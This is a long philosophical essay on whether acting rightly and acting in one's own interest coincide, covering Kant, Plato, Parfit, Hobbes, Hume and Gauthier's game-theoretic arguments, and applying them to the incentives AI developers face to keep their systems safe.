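# Whether acting well and acting in one's interest coincide, and what this means for AI developers' safety incentives

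## What it means for right action and self-interest to coincide

Moral philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether doing the right thing is also best for the person who does it. Some hold that it must be, while others think it is only in favorable circumstances. The dispute now bears on AI developers, the companies that train and deploy advanced models, because the public has to judge how far it can rely on developers' self-interest to keep their systems safe.

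The standard example is the shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who does not overcharge inexperienced customers. He charges everyone the same fixed price, so a child pays no more than an adult. Kant denies that serving customers honestly is enough to show that the man acts on principles of honesty, because a prudent merchant with brisk trade would charge fairly anyway, since "his advantage required it". Kant also sees no reason to suppose that the shopkeeper acts out of fondness for his customers.

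A seller with a brisk trade in a busy town has a business reason to charge fairly, because customers talk, compare prices and come back. He would lose that reason at a remote crossroads, selling to travellers who will never pass again, although fair prices would be just as right there.

Plato imagined a far more drastic change of circumstances. In Book 2 of *The Republic*, Glaucon defends a view he does not hold, hoping that Socrates will refute it. He tells of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. Gyges arranges to join the messengers to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would behave alike.

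Glaucon makes a prediction, that nobody with the ring would stay honest, and a judgement, that anybody who did would be a fool. One person who wore the ring and stole nothing would refute the prediction but not the judgement, since Glaucon expects onlookers to praise such a person in public and privately think him an idiot. To make the judgement clearer, he compares a thoroughly unjust man who has a perfect reputation for justice with a thoroughly just man whom everyone believes to be wicked, and who ends up on the rack. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus explains why they insist on such a strange comparison. Parents and tutors praise justice for the offices and marriages that a good name brings, which gives people a reason only to appear just.

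Honesty is in the shopkeeper's interest, but apparently not in Gyges's. If honesty benefits people only in circumstances like the shopkeeper's, then its agreement with self-interest is an accident of circumstance. Plato has Socrates argue that honesty would have been better even for Gyges, because a man who uses the ring becomes a slave to his appetites. If he is right, the agreement depends much less on circumstance.

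### What counts as self-interest

In this dispute, self-interest means whatever makes a person's own life go best over time, which includes more than money or selfish pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is good *for* someone and distinguishes this from what is morally good. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is an open question.

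Philosophers usually sort accounts of what is good for a person under three headings, which Derek Parfit set out in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. The more plausible versions count only desires about one's own life. Otherwise, Parfit points out, if I once met a sick stranger and wanted him to recover, his recovery would improve my life even if I never heard of it. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, being a good parent and moral goodness, and that the bad things might include being deceived and taking pleasure in cruelty.

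Each account faces a well-known objection. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user, for life, the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. Many people think using it would be a bad choice, because the user would have the pleasure but would have written nothing. A desire theorist can explain why, since the user wanted to write the novel and hasn't. But John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count blades of grass, and desire theory seems to imply that this is the best life for her. Objective list theorists can say that she is wasting her life, but they have to accept that some things are good for people who neither want nor enjoy them.

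The choice of account changes the answer to Glaucon. Parfit describes a man who is in effect a man with the ring: knowing all the alternatives, he would most prefer a life in which he causes other people as much pain as he can and is never detected. On the desire account, that life is best for him. On the hedonist account, it depends on how the life feels to him. If he enjoys it, he does well, but if he is cruel by compulsion and takes no joy in it, another life would be better for him, though he would not choose it. A list theorist who counts moral goodness among the goods and sadistic pleasure among the evils can say that his life goes badly in those respects, however much he wants and enjoys it. Parfit notes that the desire theorist's verdict may be hard to accept, and that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave up a purely factual account of a person's good and defined it instead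 as what the person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

The objective list theory is therefore the most favorable of the three to the idea that right action and self-interest coincide, but it does not guarantee that they do. If moral goodness is one item among several, the others can outweigh it, and Glaucon's just man on the rack has lost nearly everything else on the list.

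### Same act, same reason, one aim

People who say that honesty is good business may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the weakest sense, right action and self-interest coincide when the same act is both right and in the agent's interest, whatever the agent's motives. Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, gives the example of someone who does the right thing and saves his own life by stopping a terrorist from detonating a bomb on his flight. Finlay treats motive as a separate matter, since people can do the right thing with the worst intentions and can damage their own interest while pursuing it. He thinks the overlap between right acts and advantageous ones is small, because morality concerns only the interests of others and makes heavy demands on their behalf. His distinction between acts and motives is also useful to people who think the overlap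 is large.

A stronger claim is that whatever makes an act right also makes it in the agent's interest. This is false of the shopkeeper. Charging the child a fair price is right because she cannot tell when someone cheats her, but it is profitable because her parents would notice. Either fact could change without the other. The philosopher J. David Velleman retells Kant's example with two shopkeepers, one who gives correct change to attract more customers and one who would rather short-change people but refrains solely because it is forbidden. On a busy street, their takings might be identical for years.

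Even if right action and self-interest always called for the same acts, people could still disagree about why. Parfit makes this point about accounts of welfare. If everyone who knew the facts about what is good for them wanted exactly that, the desire theory and the objective list theory would imply the same judgment about every life, but they would "remain distinct". Their supporters would still disagree about whether deception is bad for people because they don't want it, as desire theorists think, or whether people don't want it because it is bad for them. Similarly, two people could agree that honesty is always in one's interest, while one thinks that this is what makes it right and the other thinks that it is in one's interest because living rightly is part of living well.

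The strongest claim is that acting rightly and pursuing one's own good are a single aim, so nobody could really achieve one without the other. This seems stranger to modern readers than it did to ancient ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many ancient moral philosophers took their central question to be which life is best for the person living it, and asked what part virtue plays in that life. *Altruism Versus Self-Interest*, an article in the journal *Social Philosophy and Policy*, describes how later philosophers, from Kant, Mill and Sidgwick to Rawls, Nagel and Gauthier, have typically regarded concern for one's own interest as falling outside morality. On that view, acting rightly and acting in one's interest are separate aims that may or may not coincide, a separation Plato's Socrates would have rejected.

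### How far a coincidence extends

Suppose for simplicity that each situation *s* contains one right act, R(*s*), and one act that would serve the agent best, I(*s*). Right action and self-interest coincide over a set of situations *S* when R(*s*) = I(*s*) for every *s* in *S*.

For Kant's merchant, *S* includes sales to regular customers and sales to children whose parents will hear about it. It excludes the sale to the traveller at the crossroads. If the town posts its usual prices along the road, the traveller knows what he ought to pay and the merchant loses the sale by overcharging him, so *S* now includes that sale too. The larger *S* is, the less accidental the coincidence, because more would have to change before right action and self-interest stopped coinciding.

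One set is larger than another only if it contains everything in the other and more. Counting cases can mislead, since a set might cover 999 sales in every thousand and omit the one in which cheating would make the shopkeeper rich. Kant discusses something close to this in the case of a man in difficulties who wonders whether to make a promise he does not mean to keep. A prudent man sees that losing people's trust could harm him more than the trouble the lie would spare him, and he may well make honesty a habit. Kant grants that keeping to the habit is safer, but adds that abandoning it "can sometimes be very advantageous".

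Necessary identity is the limiting case, in which *S* contains every possible situation, including those that will never arise. Right action and self-interest cannot diverge in this case, because one is defined by the other or is part of it. One possible situation in which the right act is worse for the agent is enough to defeat a claim of identity, so a magic ring is a fair argument against it even though no such ring exists. The same ring is no argument against the modest claim that honesty benefits shopkeepers in busy towns. Evidence that honest firms have prospered could never establish identity, however much of it there was, because it comes only from situations that have occurred.

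Much of the practical interest lies in cases between the single shop and every possible world. In *Human Morality*, Scheffler (1992) argues that the extent of conflict between morality and self-interest is "not fixed or immutable", since human practices and institutions help determine how often it occurs. He calls this relation potential congruence, and he rejects both the view that the two ultimately coincide and the view that they are diametrically opposed. In the terms used above, people can enlarge *S*, as the town did when it posted its prices, or let it shrink.

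### The egoist and the moralist

An egoist holds that all of an agent's reasons for acting, including moral ones, ultimately rest on the agent's own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes this kind of view from psychological egoism, the thesis that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. Glaucon's prediction about the two rings is close to that thesis, but an egoist about reasons need not believe it. She can accept that soldiers throw themselves on grenades to save others, and still think they lacked sufficient reason to do so. Ethical egoists hold that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises her self-interest. The "if and only if" means that the right act is always the one that best serves her interest, and the "because" adds that serving her interest is the reason she ought to do it. Rational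 egoists make the parallel claim about what a person ought to do, without restricting it to morality. They can therefore say that conventional morality and self-interest sometimes conflict, and that the agent should then follow her interest. Either kind of egoist might still run a shop honestly because it served her interest.

Moralists, of whom Kant is the standard example, hold that people ought to do what is right because it is right, whether or not it benefits them. They can accept that honesty is sometimes in one's interest and that duty need not be unpleasant. Kant even considers securing one's own happiness at least indirectly a duty, since discontented people are more easily tempted to neglect their other duties. But he objects to basing right conduct on its rewards. He writes that conformity to the moral law that is not for the law's own sake is "only contingent and precarious".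 He also denies that the shopkeeper's fair dealing has moral worth, meaning the credit an agent earns for a right act, not the rightness of the act. The moralist and the egoist can agree about every sale the merchant makes in the busy town, but they are likely to disagree about what he should charge at the crossroads.

### When the agent is a company

A company's interest is harder to identify than that of a shopkeeper who works alone. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have well-being, and the usual accounts of welfare fit a firm badly. A firm feels no pleasure, so a hedonist can find interests only in the people connected with it. It does have plans and targets, which are something like desires. Other goods that feature in accounts of welfare, such as friendship and good parenting, don't apply to it. The practical approach is to define a developer's interest as its profit,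 survival and standing over time, and to leave open whether these amount to welfare.

The company's interest differs from the interests of its owners, executives and employees. Suppose that a developer could spend three more months testing a model before release. The delay would reduce the firm's revenue and perhaps lose it a lead over a rival, but it would also give some protection against a failure that might ruin the company. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's sales bears the cost immediately and may have left by the time anything goes wrong. Shareholders can ordinarily lose no more than they paid for their shares, and those who foresee trouble early enough can sell to someone who doesn't. An engineer with stock options shares some of the shareholders' hopes, but she may also have to live with having helped build a model that caused harm. All of them also have a personal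 interest in the model's safety, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts, because they live in the world where it will be used.

A claim that safety serves self-interest is incomplete unless it specifies whose interest. A developer that cuts its testing short may harm its own long-term interest even though everyone who voted for the cut benefited. Conversely, executives may value a reputation for caution that costs shareholders money.

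It is also harder to attribute reasons to a company than to a person. Two directors may vote for the same delay, one because she fears a lawsuit and the other because he thinks an early release would be wrong. There may then be no single answer to whether the company acted from duty or from interest.

### Safe for whom

The word "safety" also has two meanings, and one is safety for the customer. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's database, she notices, complains and may switch to another supplier. A developer that works to prevent this is much like Kant's merchant in the busy town, provided that its customers can recognise the fault and have another supplier to switch to.

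The other is safety for everyone else. Suppose that the assistant works flawlessly for a customer who is using it to break into a hospital's computers. The customer has no reason to stop buying it, and the hospital's patients can't withhold their business because they never bought it. Economists call such a harm an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide or trade. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells good lamp oil at a fair price but tips the dregs into the stream behind his shop treats his customers honestly while harming his neighbours downstream.

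Some safety measures serve both users and bystanders, since a model that behaves unpredictably endangers both. Others help one group and hurt the other. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is more useful to the person giving them, but some people give harmful instructions. If the developer trains the model to refuse those, it will probably also refuse some honest customers, who will find the product worse.

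A developer can still lose out when its systems harm outsiders. Victims may sue, legislators may pass laws, and customers who read about the harm may leave. Each of these prospects is a safety incentive, a gain or avoided loss that gives the developer a self-interested reason to reduce the harm its systems may do. But they all depend on someone tracing the harm to its source and having the power to penalize the developer, whereas a dissatisfied customer with another supplier only has to stop buying.

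## The egoist position: morality is justified by what it does for the agent

An egoist thinks justice can be defended only by its rewards, which Glaucon asked Socrates to leave out of his defence. On this view, a person has reason to be honest only to the extent that honesty makes her own life go better.

Suppose a customer drops a hundred dollars in a shop, leaves, and will never figure out where she lost it. A psychological egoist thinks the cashier is pursuing his own welfare even if he runs after her with the money. A rational egoist thinks he should keep it if that is best for him, and an ethical egoist would add that keeping it is then morally right.

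### Whether people want anything else

Egoists about reasons have often relied on psychological egoism. If people can be motivated only by their own welfare, there seems little point in moral requirements that go beyond it.

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, made the best-known objection to egoism. He argued that welfare comes from getting what we want, so it cannot be the only thing we want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with hockey. A player gets something out of a game only if she wants to play it for its own sake. If she wanted only her own welfare, she would have nothing to get it from. Likewise, helping a neighbour makes the helper happy only if she wanted the neighbour to do well.

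Butler's argument refutes the idea that people want only some abstract thing called welfare, but an egoist can accept much of it. People do want particular things, such as a game of hockey, but they may want all of them for themselves, and their welfare may simply consist in satisfying those wants. The pleasure of helping does not prove that the helper cared about her neighbour, because she may have enjoyed having the power to help.

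The soldier who throws himself on a grenade is a harder case for the egoist. The egoist can reply that the soldier could not have lived with the guilt of holding back. That may be true of some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it true of all, and a man who would feel such guilt probably already cares about doing right. The egoist can also reply that the soldier did what he most wanted to do. But in that sense every intentional act is self-interested, and a soldier who pushed a comrade onto the grenade to save himself would be no more selfish than the one who jumped.

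The psychologist Daniel Batson tested the guilt explanation and several others like it. He had found that people who feel more empathy for someone in need are more likely to help, so he gave participants ways to get the supposed selfish benefit without helping. Some could easily escape the distressing situation, some believed that nobody would know whether they had helped, and some learned that few others had volunteered, which made refusing less shameful. The people with high empathy still helped. Altruism predicted the results better than any of the selfish motives Batson tested, though an egoist can still reply that these people didn't expect leaving to end their distress.

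Gregory Kavka, a philosopher sympathetic to Hobbes, proposed a weaker view called predominant egoism. It holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and mostly do so when the sacrifice is small and the benefit large, or when friends, family or a favourite cause will gain. This is much easier to believe, but if people sometimes make sacrifices, a morality that requires them does not require the impossible, and the argument from psychology to ethics no longer works.

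### Identity by definition

Ethical egoism defines acting rightly as doing what is best for oneself, so the two necessarily coincide, even for Gyges, whose magic ring made him invisible. If killing the king and taking the throne gave him the best life open to him, then on this view he acted rightly.

Defining right action as whatever serves the agent doesn't tell someone whether being honest, keeping her promises and leaving other people's money alone would be good for her. An ethical egoist has to find that out in the same way as anybody else. What serves the agent may also still conflict with what most people call right.

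Egoism obviously conflicts with common moral views when an agent benefits from harming or neglecting others. Most people think that a passer-by must rescue a drowning stranger if she would only get a sleeve wet. For an ethical egoist, that depends on what the rescuer would gain, which may be nothing if nobody is watching and the stranger could never repay her. Egoism also changes which duties matter most. A donor might benefit more from helping the local opera society refurbish its hall than from giving to famine relief, and egoism would then tell her to put the hall first.

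Some egoists reply that a moral theory may correct common opinion. But they also cite common opinion in their own favour when they point out that most people think you may keep your job even if somebody else would benefit slightly more from having it, which utilitarians find hard to explain. If egoists count that judgement as evidence for their theory, they should also count the judgement about the drowning stranger as evidence against it.

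A neater reply is to defend only rational egoism and stop claiming that egoism is a theory of morality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises. But this gives up the claim that acting well and acting in one's interest are the same thing. A rational egoist can tell the cashier that he has most reason to keep the hundred dollars, but she has not shown that keeping it is right. To show that, she would need the further premise that the best moral theory must tell people what they have most reason to do.

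### Why me, and why not everyone?

Rational egoism faces its own difficulty. If I claimed that everyone should promote the welfare of blue-eyed people, you would ask what is so special about blue eyes. The egoist thinks she should promote the welfare of one person, herself, and it is fair to ask what is so special about her.

An egoist might say that "because it will make me better off" is a reason nobody questions, whereas "because they have blue eyes" needs explaining. Sidgwick's deeper defence was that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental, so each of us is concerned with the quality of our own existence in a way we are not concerned with anybody else's. But utilitarians also believe people are distinct individuals, and they don't conclude that each should look after himself.

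Parfit's objection to rational egoism starts from its claim that it makes no difference when a benefit comes. On this view, a young woman ought to pay into a pension if her life as a whole will go better for it, even if she now cares nothing about her old age. She may ask why she should act on a desire she doesn't yet have. If the egoist answers that only the amount of good matters, not its timing, a utilitarian can add that it doesn't matter whose good it is either. Rational egoism lies between serving one's present desires and serving everyone, and its defenders have to explain why it matters whose good it is when its timing doesn't.

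The philosopher A. C. Ewing raised a simpler objection. Egoists must deny that a child's being about to drown is, by itself, any reason to save her. They must also deny that having made a promise is, by itself, a reason to keep it. Most people who think their own interest gives them reasons think they have other reasons as well. Egoists cannot meet this objection by showing that rescuing children is usually rewarding, because the objection concerns the cases where it isn't.

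### Advice for rivals

Two hockey fans want the last seat at a game. According to ethical egoism, each ought to take it, though only one can. Critics have called this inconsistent, but the egoist is advising each fan separately, not claiming that both can succeed. An egoist can think a rival ought to take the seat and still hope he doesn't, just as a chess player can see her opponent's best move and hope he misses it.

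G. E. Moore made the related charge that egoists contradict themselves. He argued that everyone has reason to promote whatever is really good, so an egoist can't consistently call something "my good" and leave others free to ignore it. The philosopher David Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, replies with the example of a nuclear waste dump. If he is more likely to survive with the dump in the Antarctic than in Allegheny County, where he lived, he has a reason to want it in the Antarctic. Anyone else whose survival depends on putting it there has the same reason, but people whose survival doesn't depend on it do not. He adds that if Moore were right, the standard economic theory of rational choice would fail along with egoism.

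Gauthier found a puzzle about consistency in a game for three egoists. A, B and C must each show heads or tails without communicating. If all three show heads, each wins a dollar, and no one can gain by switching alone. But if C shows heads, A and B can gain by both switching to tails, which lets them take C's dollar. If C anticipates this, she will show tails. A and B then do better by returning to heads, and so C should return to heads as well. Any one player can do her best, but all three cannot do their best while also taking every chance to gain by coordinating. Gauthier warned against drawing too firm a conclusion from this, and a single egoist may regard it as merely unfortunate.

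Egoism is a peculiar morality because its believers would prefer to keep it to themselves. A sensible egoist has good reason to tell her neighbours that egoism is self-defeating, act unselfishly when they are watching, and shift as many burdens onto them as she can. She could hardly cite her theory to justify herself to the people she cheats, or resent them for acting on it. This doesn't refute egoism as an account of reasons, but it does make egoism a poor candidate for a moral code, if a moral code is something that people teach their children and hold each other to.

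### Better off not thinking like an egoist

Rule egoists assess rules instead of individual acts. They hold that an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would be best for the agent to live by. This view is attractive because a shopkeeper who considers afresh whether to cheat each customer will sometimes misjudge the risk, and temptation will bias his estimates. He may do better by never cheating anyone.

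But suppose that on one occasion he knows for certain that cheating will leave him better off. If the rule egoist lets him cheat, the rule was only a rule of thumb. If she tells him to be honest, she is asking him to accept a loss, and it is hard to see what he gets in return. She can say that the rule has served him well so far, but he could cheat now and still keep those benefits.

Parfit offered a subtler way for egoists to recommend honesty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that his car has broken down in the desert at night. He promises the only other driver nearby, a stranger, a large reward for taking him home, but he can pay only once they arrive. He cannot deceive people, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he already knows that he won't pay. The stranger sees this in his face and drives off. Parfit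 would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

An egoist could therefore have egoistic reasons to stop thinking like an egoist. Parfit did not consider this a refutation of the self-interest theory, which is about what people have reason to do and doesn't imply that constant attention to their own interest is good for them. But he also denied that an act must be rational if it was rational to become the sort of person who would do it. The rescued driver was wise to become someone who would pay his rescuer, but paying is worse for him and therefore irrational by the standards of self-interest.

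The driver's trouble was that he couldn't deceive anyone, which may not be true of most people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who behaves well for long enough will usually win other people's trust, since they often can't see his motives and may not care about them. Giving up egoism is also risky, because someone who has come to believe in duty might one day feel bound to make a ruinous sacrifice. For a competent liar, it looks safer to remain an egoist and behave decently most of the time.

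### The Foole and the knave

Thomas Hobbes considered whether decent behavior serves an egoist in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government would live in constant fear of attack, and that it is rational for them to make and keep agreements, which he called covenants. A character called the Foole grants that breaking a covenant is unjust, but asks whether it might still be reasonable when it brings a man enough power to ignore everyone's disapproval.

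*The Resurgence of the Foole* presents the difficulty as a game in which one party has to act first. Each would most like to break the covenant while the other keeps it, but would rather both keep it than both break it. The first party sees that if she does her part, the other will gain by not doing his. So she breaks the covenant, he breaks it in self-defence, and both get their third choice of the four outcomes.

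Hobbes replies that we should judge a choice by what the person could reasonably expect, not by how it turned out. A man who betrays his allies and prospers was lucky. Without a government, nobody can defend himself alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can keep them only as long as they misjudge him, which he cannot reasonably count on. If they find him out and expel him, he is likely to die.

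Hobbes's answer to the Foole is a good one for a man in great danger who has observant allies, but it is less persuasive to a man who keeps his opinions to himself or whose allies would only complain. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, reads the answer as a political one, because Hobbes also relied on a powerful sovereign to enforce covenants. Punishment gives people a reason to keep their word, but it doesn't change what they care about, so they would still break a covenant whenever the sovereign wasn't looking.

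In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a "sensible knave" who lives in an orderly society and has no wish to damage it. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. But he thinks the wisest man follows the rule and also profits from the exceptions, such as a fraud that would greatly enlarge his fortune without noticeably harming society.

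Hume admitted that someone who needs an answer to the knave will be hard to satisfy, but he observed that knaves tend to overreach. They intend to cheat in moderation and in secret, but one temptation leads to another until they lose their reputations. He also thought that an honest man's peace of mind and pleasure in looking back on his own conduct are worth far more than anything the knave can buy.

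The danger of overreaching gives a knave reason to be careful, but he can be careful without becoming honest. Peace of mind is a benefit of honesty only for people whose conscience would otherwise trouble them. Hume did not claim that he could argue the knave into having a conscience.

### Meeting the same person again

The prisoner's dilemma can make Hobbes's point about losing allies more exact. Two people each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and his victim gets 0. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because he gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two egoists will therefore both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

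Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, uses Hobbes's state of nature as an example. You are safer or richer if you keep your right to attack your neighbour, whether or not he gives up his right to attack you. Your neighbour reasons the same way, and you end up in a war that neither of you wanted. AI developers who would all prefer a slower race may face similar choices.

The same problem can arise without weapons or enemies. In an example that Gauthier adapts from the political scientist Russell Hardin, each of ten people can pay $5 for something that gives all ten of them a benefit of $1. If everyone pays, each receives $10 for his $5. But whatever the others do, each person is $4 better off not paying, so nobody pays. This wouldn't happen in a perfectly competitive market, where everyone can pursue his own gain without making others worse off. Gauthier thinks this is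 why economists overlooked the problem for so long, and he gives pollution as an example of it.

Things change if the same two people keep meeting. Suppose that each cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Suppose also that each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This number, the discount factor, is lower if he is impatient or thinks that the relationship may end soon. Somebody who cooperates in every round gets payoffs worth

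3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If he cheats now, he gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. For example, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14 when δ is 0.9, but cheating is worth more when δ is 0.4, at about 5.7 compared with 5 for cooperation.

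Two patient egoists can therefore cooperate indefinitely without caring about each other. But if each expects the other to cheat from the start, cheating is the best response however patient they are. The calculation shows that an egoist has no reason to abandon a cooperative relationship, but it doesn't show that such a relationship will form.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier wanted a stronger result. Someone who keeps her word only because she fears retaliation is still choosing whatever benefits her most, so she is not restraining herself. He argued that a person can benefit from acquiring a real disposition to cooperate, even if she will face only one prisoner's dilemma in her life.

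The egoist says she makes the best of every situation, and that if others won't cooperate with her, that is their doing. Gauthier replies that her way of choosing affects which situations she gets into. People who can tell she will cheat have no reason to cooperate, so she never gets the chance to earn 3. Someone who cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, and cheats those she expects to cheat, will earn 3 whenever she meets someone like herself. If she can recognise egoists, she will do no worse against them than another egoist would.

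In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called such a person a constrained maximiser, and someone who always takes the most profitable option a straightforward maximiser. Under the full definition, which Mintoff quotes, a constrained maximiser is willing to join in a shared practice if she would do at least as well with everyone following it as with everyone acting separately, and if it would give her close to a fair share of the benefits. She actually joins in only when, given how many others are likely to cooperate, she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated.

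A constrained maximiser's prospects depend on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions, and Gauthier assumed that they can do so only imperfectly. He scaled the payoffs so that cheating a cooperator is worth 1 and being cheated is worth 0. Cooperating is worth *u′* to each party and not cooperating is worth *u*, where 0 < *u* < *u′* < 1. Constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, he cheats her with probability *q*. In all other encounters nobody cooperates and both parties get *u*.

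A constrained maximiser starts from *u*, gains *u′* − *u* when she recognises one of her own kind, and loses *u* when somebody cheats her. On average she can expect

*u* + *rp*(*u′* − *u*) − (1 − *r*)*qu*.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from *u*, and gains 1 − *u* whenever he manages to cheat a constrained maximiser. He can expect

*u* + *rq*(1 − *u*).

Constraint pays if the former amount exceeds the latter. Dividing by *rq*(*u′* − *u*) and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

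*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*u′* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u*/[*r*(*u′* − *u*)].

If *u′* = 2/3, *u* = 1/3 and *r* = 1/2, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so constrained maximisers do better only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a cheat. If they recognise each other in two encounters out of three and a cheat fools them in one out of five, the ratio is 10/3. A constrained maximiser can then expect about 0.411, slightly more than the 0.4 a straightforward maximiser can expect.

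The result depends on how many other people are constrained. With the same payoffs, the required ratio is 11 if one person in ten is constrained, but only about 2.1 if nine in ten are. If the ratio stays at 10/3, constraint is no longer in the agent's interest once fewer than three-sevenths of the population practise it. Gauthier's argument therefore gives an honest person surrounded by cheats no reason to stay honest, even if doing so may be admirable.

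Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation and finds a deeper problem. He suggests that the argument may apply only to a single rational person who joins a population following fixed rules. The formula takes *r* as given, but if everyone is deciding what kind of person to be, *r* depends on those decisions.

Gauthier admits that an agent might sometimes do best by only pretending to be constrained by morality. He answers that other people may be too hard to fool, or the strain of pretending too great. His reply is reasonable for most people most of the time, but it makes the case for morality depend on how bad the agent is at lying.

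A further difficulty arises even if nobody can pretend. Suppose a constrained maximiser's partner has already done his part. She knows she could now cheat him and come out ahead. Gauthier agrees that she does not maximise her own gain when she cooperates, even over her whole life, and describes the choice to become a cooperator as "the egoist's last act as an egoist". He thinks that if it was rational to adopt the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit's example of the rescued driver suggests otherwise. At most, the argument shows that it is in a person's interest to become someone who keeps agreements. Whenever she then keeps a costly agreement, the right act and the profitable one still differ.

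Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how people come to internalise such a disposition. He proposes that repeated dealings create social conventions that support honest behavior and spread information about who can be trusted. This makes the theory more realistic, but it brings back the repeated dealings that Gauthier was trying to do without. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier stopped defending his 1986 theory in 1993 and later decided that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong place to start. He turned to the assurance game, in which each party wants to cooperate so long as the others do. This is an easier problem because nobody gains by cheating a cooperator.

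### What the bargain leaves out

All these arguments are strongest when cheats are likely to be found out. In the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, a cheat who is discovered loses 2 in every later round, which has a present value of 18. Cheating once gains him 2, so it benefits him whenever the chance of discovery is below one in nine, and a knave who chooses when to cheat can often keep the chance below that. Constrained maximisers are also vulnerable to good liars. The right-hand side of Gauthier's condition is always greater than 1, so constraint is never in their interest if cheats fool them as often as they recognise each other.

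The threat of retaliation also works only if the parties expect to meet again. If two egoists know that their tenth meeting will be their last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Since both will cheat in the tenth meeting whatever happens in the ninth, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. People seldom know exactly when a relationship will end, but a trader who is about to emigrate knows roughly. Even when the relationship would continue, the gain from a single betrayal can outweigh everything the cheater loses later. At a discount factor of 0.9, an egoist who could get more than 21 by cheating once, instead of the usual 5, should cheat. A soldier who dies by throwing himself on a grenade cannot benefit from anyone's later cooperation.

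Constrained maximisers would cooperate even in a last round if they could recognise one another. But they have no reason to cooperate with people who have nothing to offer. As *u′* falls towards *u*, the ratio in Gauthier's condition rises without limit, so when a person would gain almost nothing from cooperation, only near-perfect insight into others could make constraint worth her while. She would do at least as well by ignoring the weak, and might do better by robbing them if they can't defend themselves.

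Chiotis notes that a theory of this kind has to explain why people who take no interest in each other should not exploit those weaker than themselves. Gauthier tried to rule out exploitation by requiring that nobody bring to the bargain gains made by leaving others worse off. But the reason he gave for accepting this requirement was the prospect of cooperating with those others. In *Morals by Agreement*, he accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth therefore fall outside a morality founded on mutual benefit. Most people think we owe them more protection because they are so easy to harm, but an egoist who can harm them safely has less reason to hold back.

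## The view that acting well is part of the agent's own good

Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics held that acting well is part of a person's own good, so robbing the weak harms the robber even when nobody can retaliate. Philosophers call this view eudaimonism, after the Greek *eudaimonia*. Translators usually write "happiness", but the word means success in life as a whole and doesn't require a good mood. Ethical egoism also makes right action and self-interest coincide, but does so by defining right action as whatever serves the agent.

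On this view, Kant's merchant has a self-interested reason to charge a fair price even at the remote crossroads, where the traveller will never come back, because if he cheated he would have to go on living as a man who cheats travellers.

### Justice as order in the soul

Socrates has to answer Glaucon without assuming what he wants to prove. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains, he can't just define justice as happiness, and he must describe something his listeners can recognise as justice. He also can't define justice by listing kinds of just acts, because they have exceptions. For example, returning what you borrowed is usually just, but not if you borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad.

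Socrates therefore begins with a city, where he hopes justice will be easier to see. A good city has rulers, soldiers and producers, and it is just when each class does its own work. He then argues that the soul also has three parts. A thirsty man may refuse to drink because he judges that drinking would be bad for him. Since one thing cannot be for and against the same object at the same time and in the same respect, Socrates assigns the thirst to appetite and the refusal to reason. Leontius longs to stare at some corpses and is furious with himself for it. Socrates assigns this anger to spirit, the part concerned with honour.

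In a just person, reason knows what is good for the whole soul and rules it. Spirit holds to reason's judgements despite pain and pleasure, and appetite accepts reason's rule. Justice is then roughly the health of the soul, so asking whether being just is in a person's interest begins to look like asking whether being healthy is.

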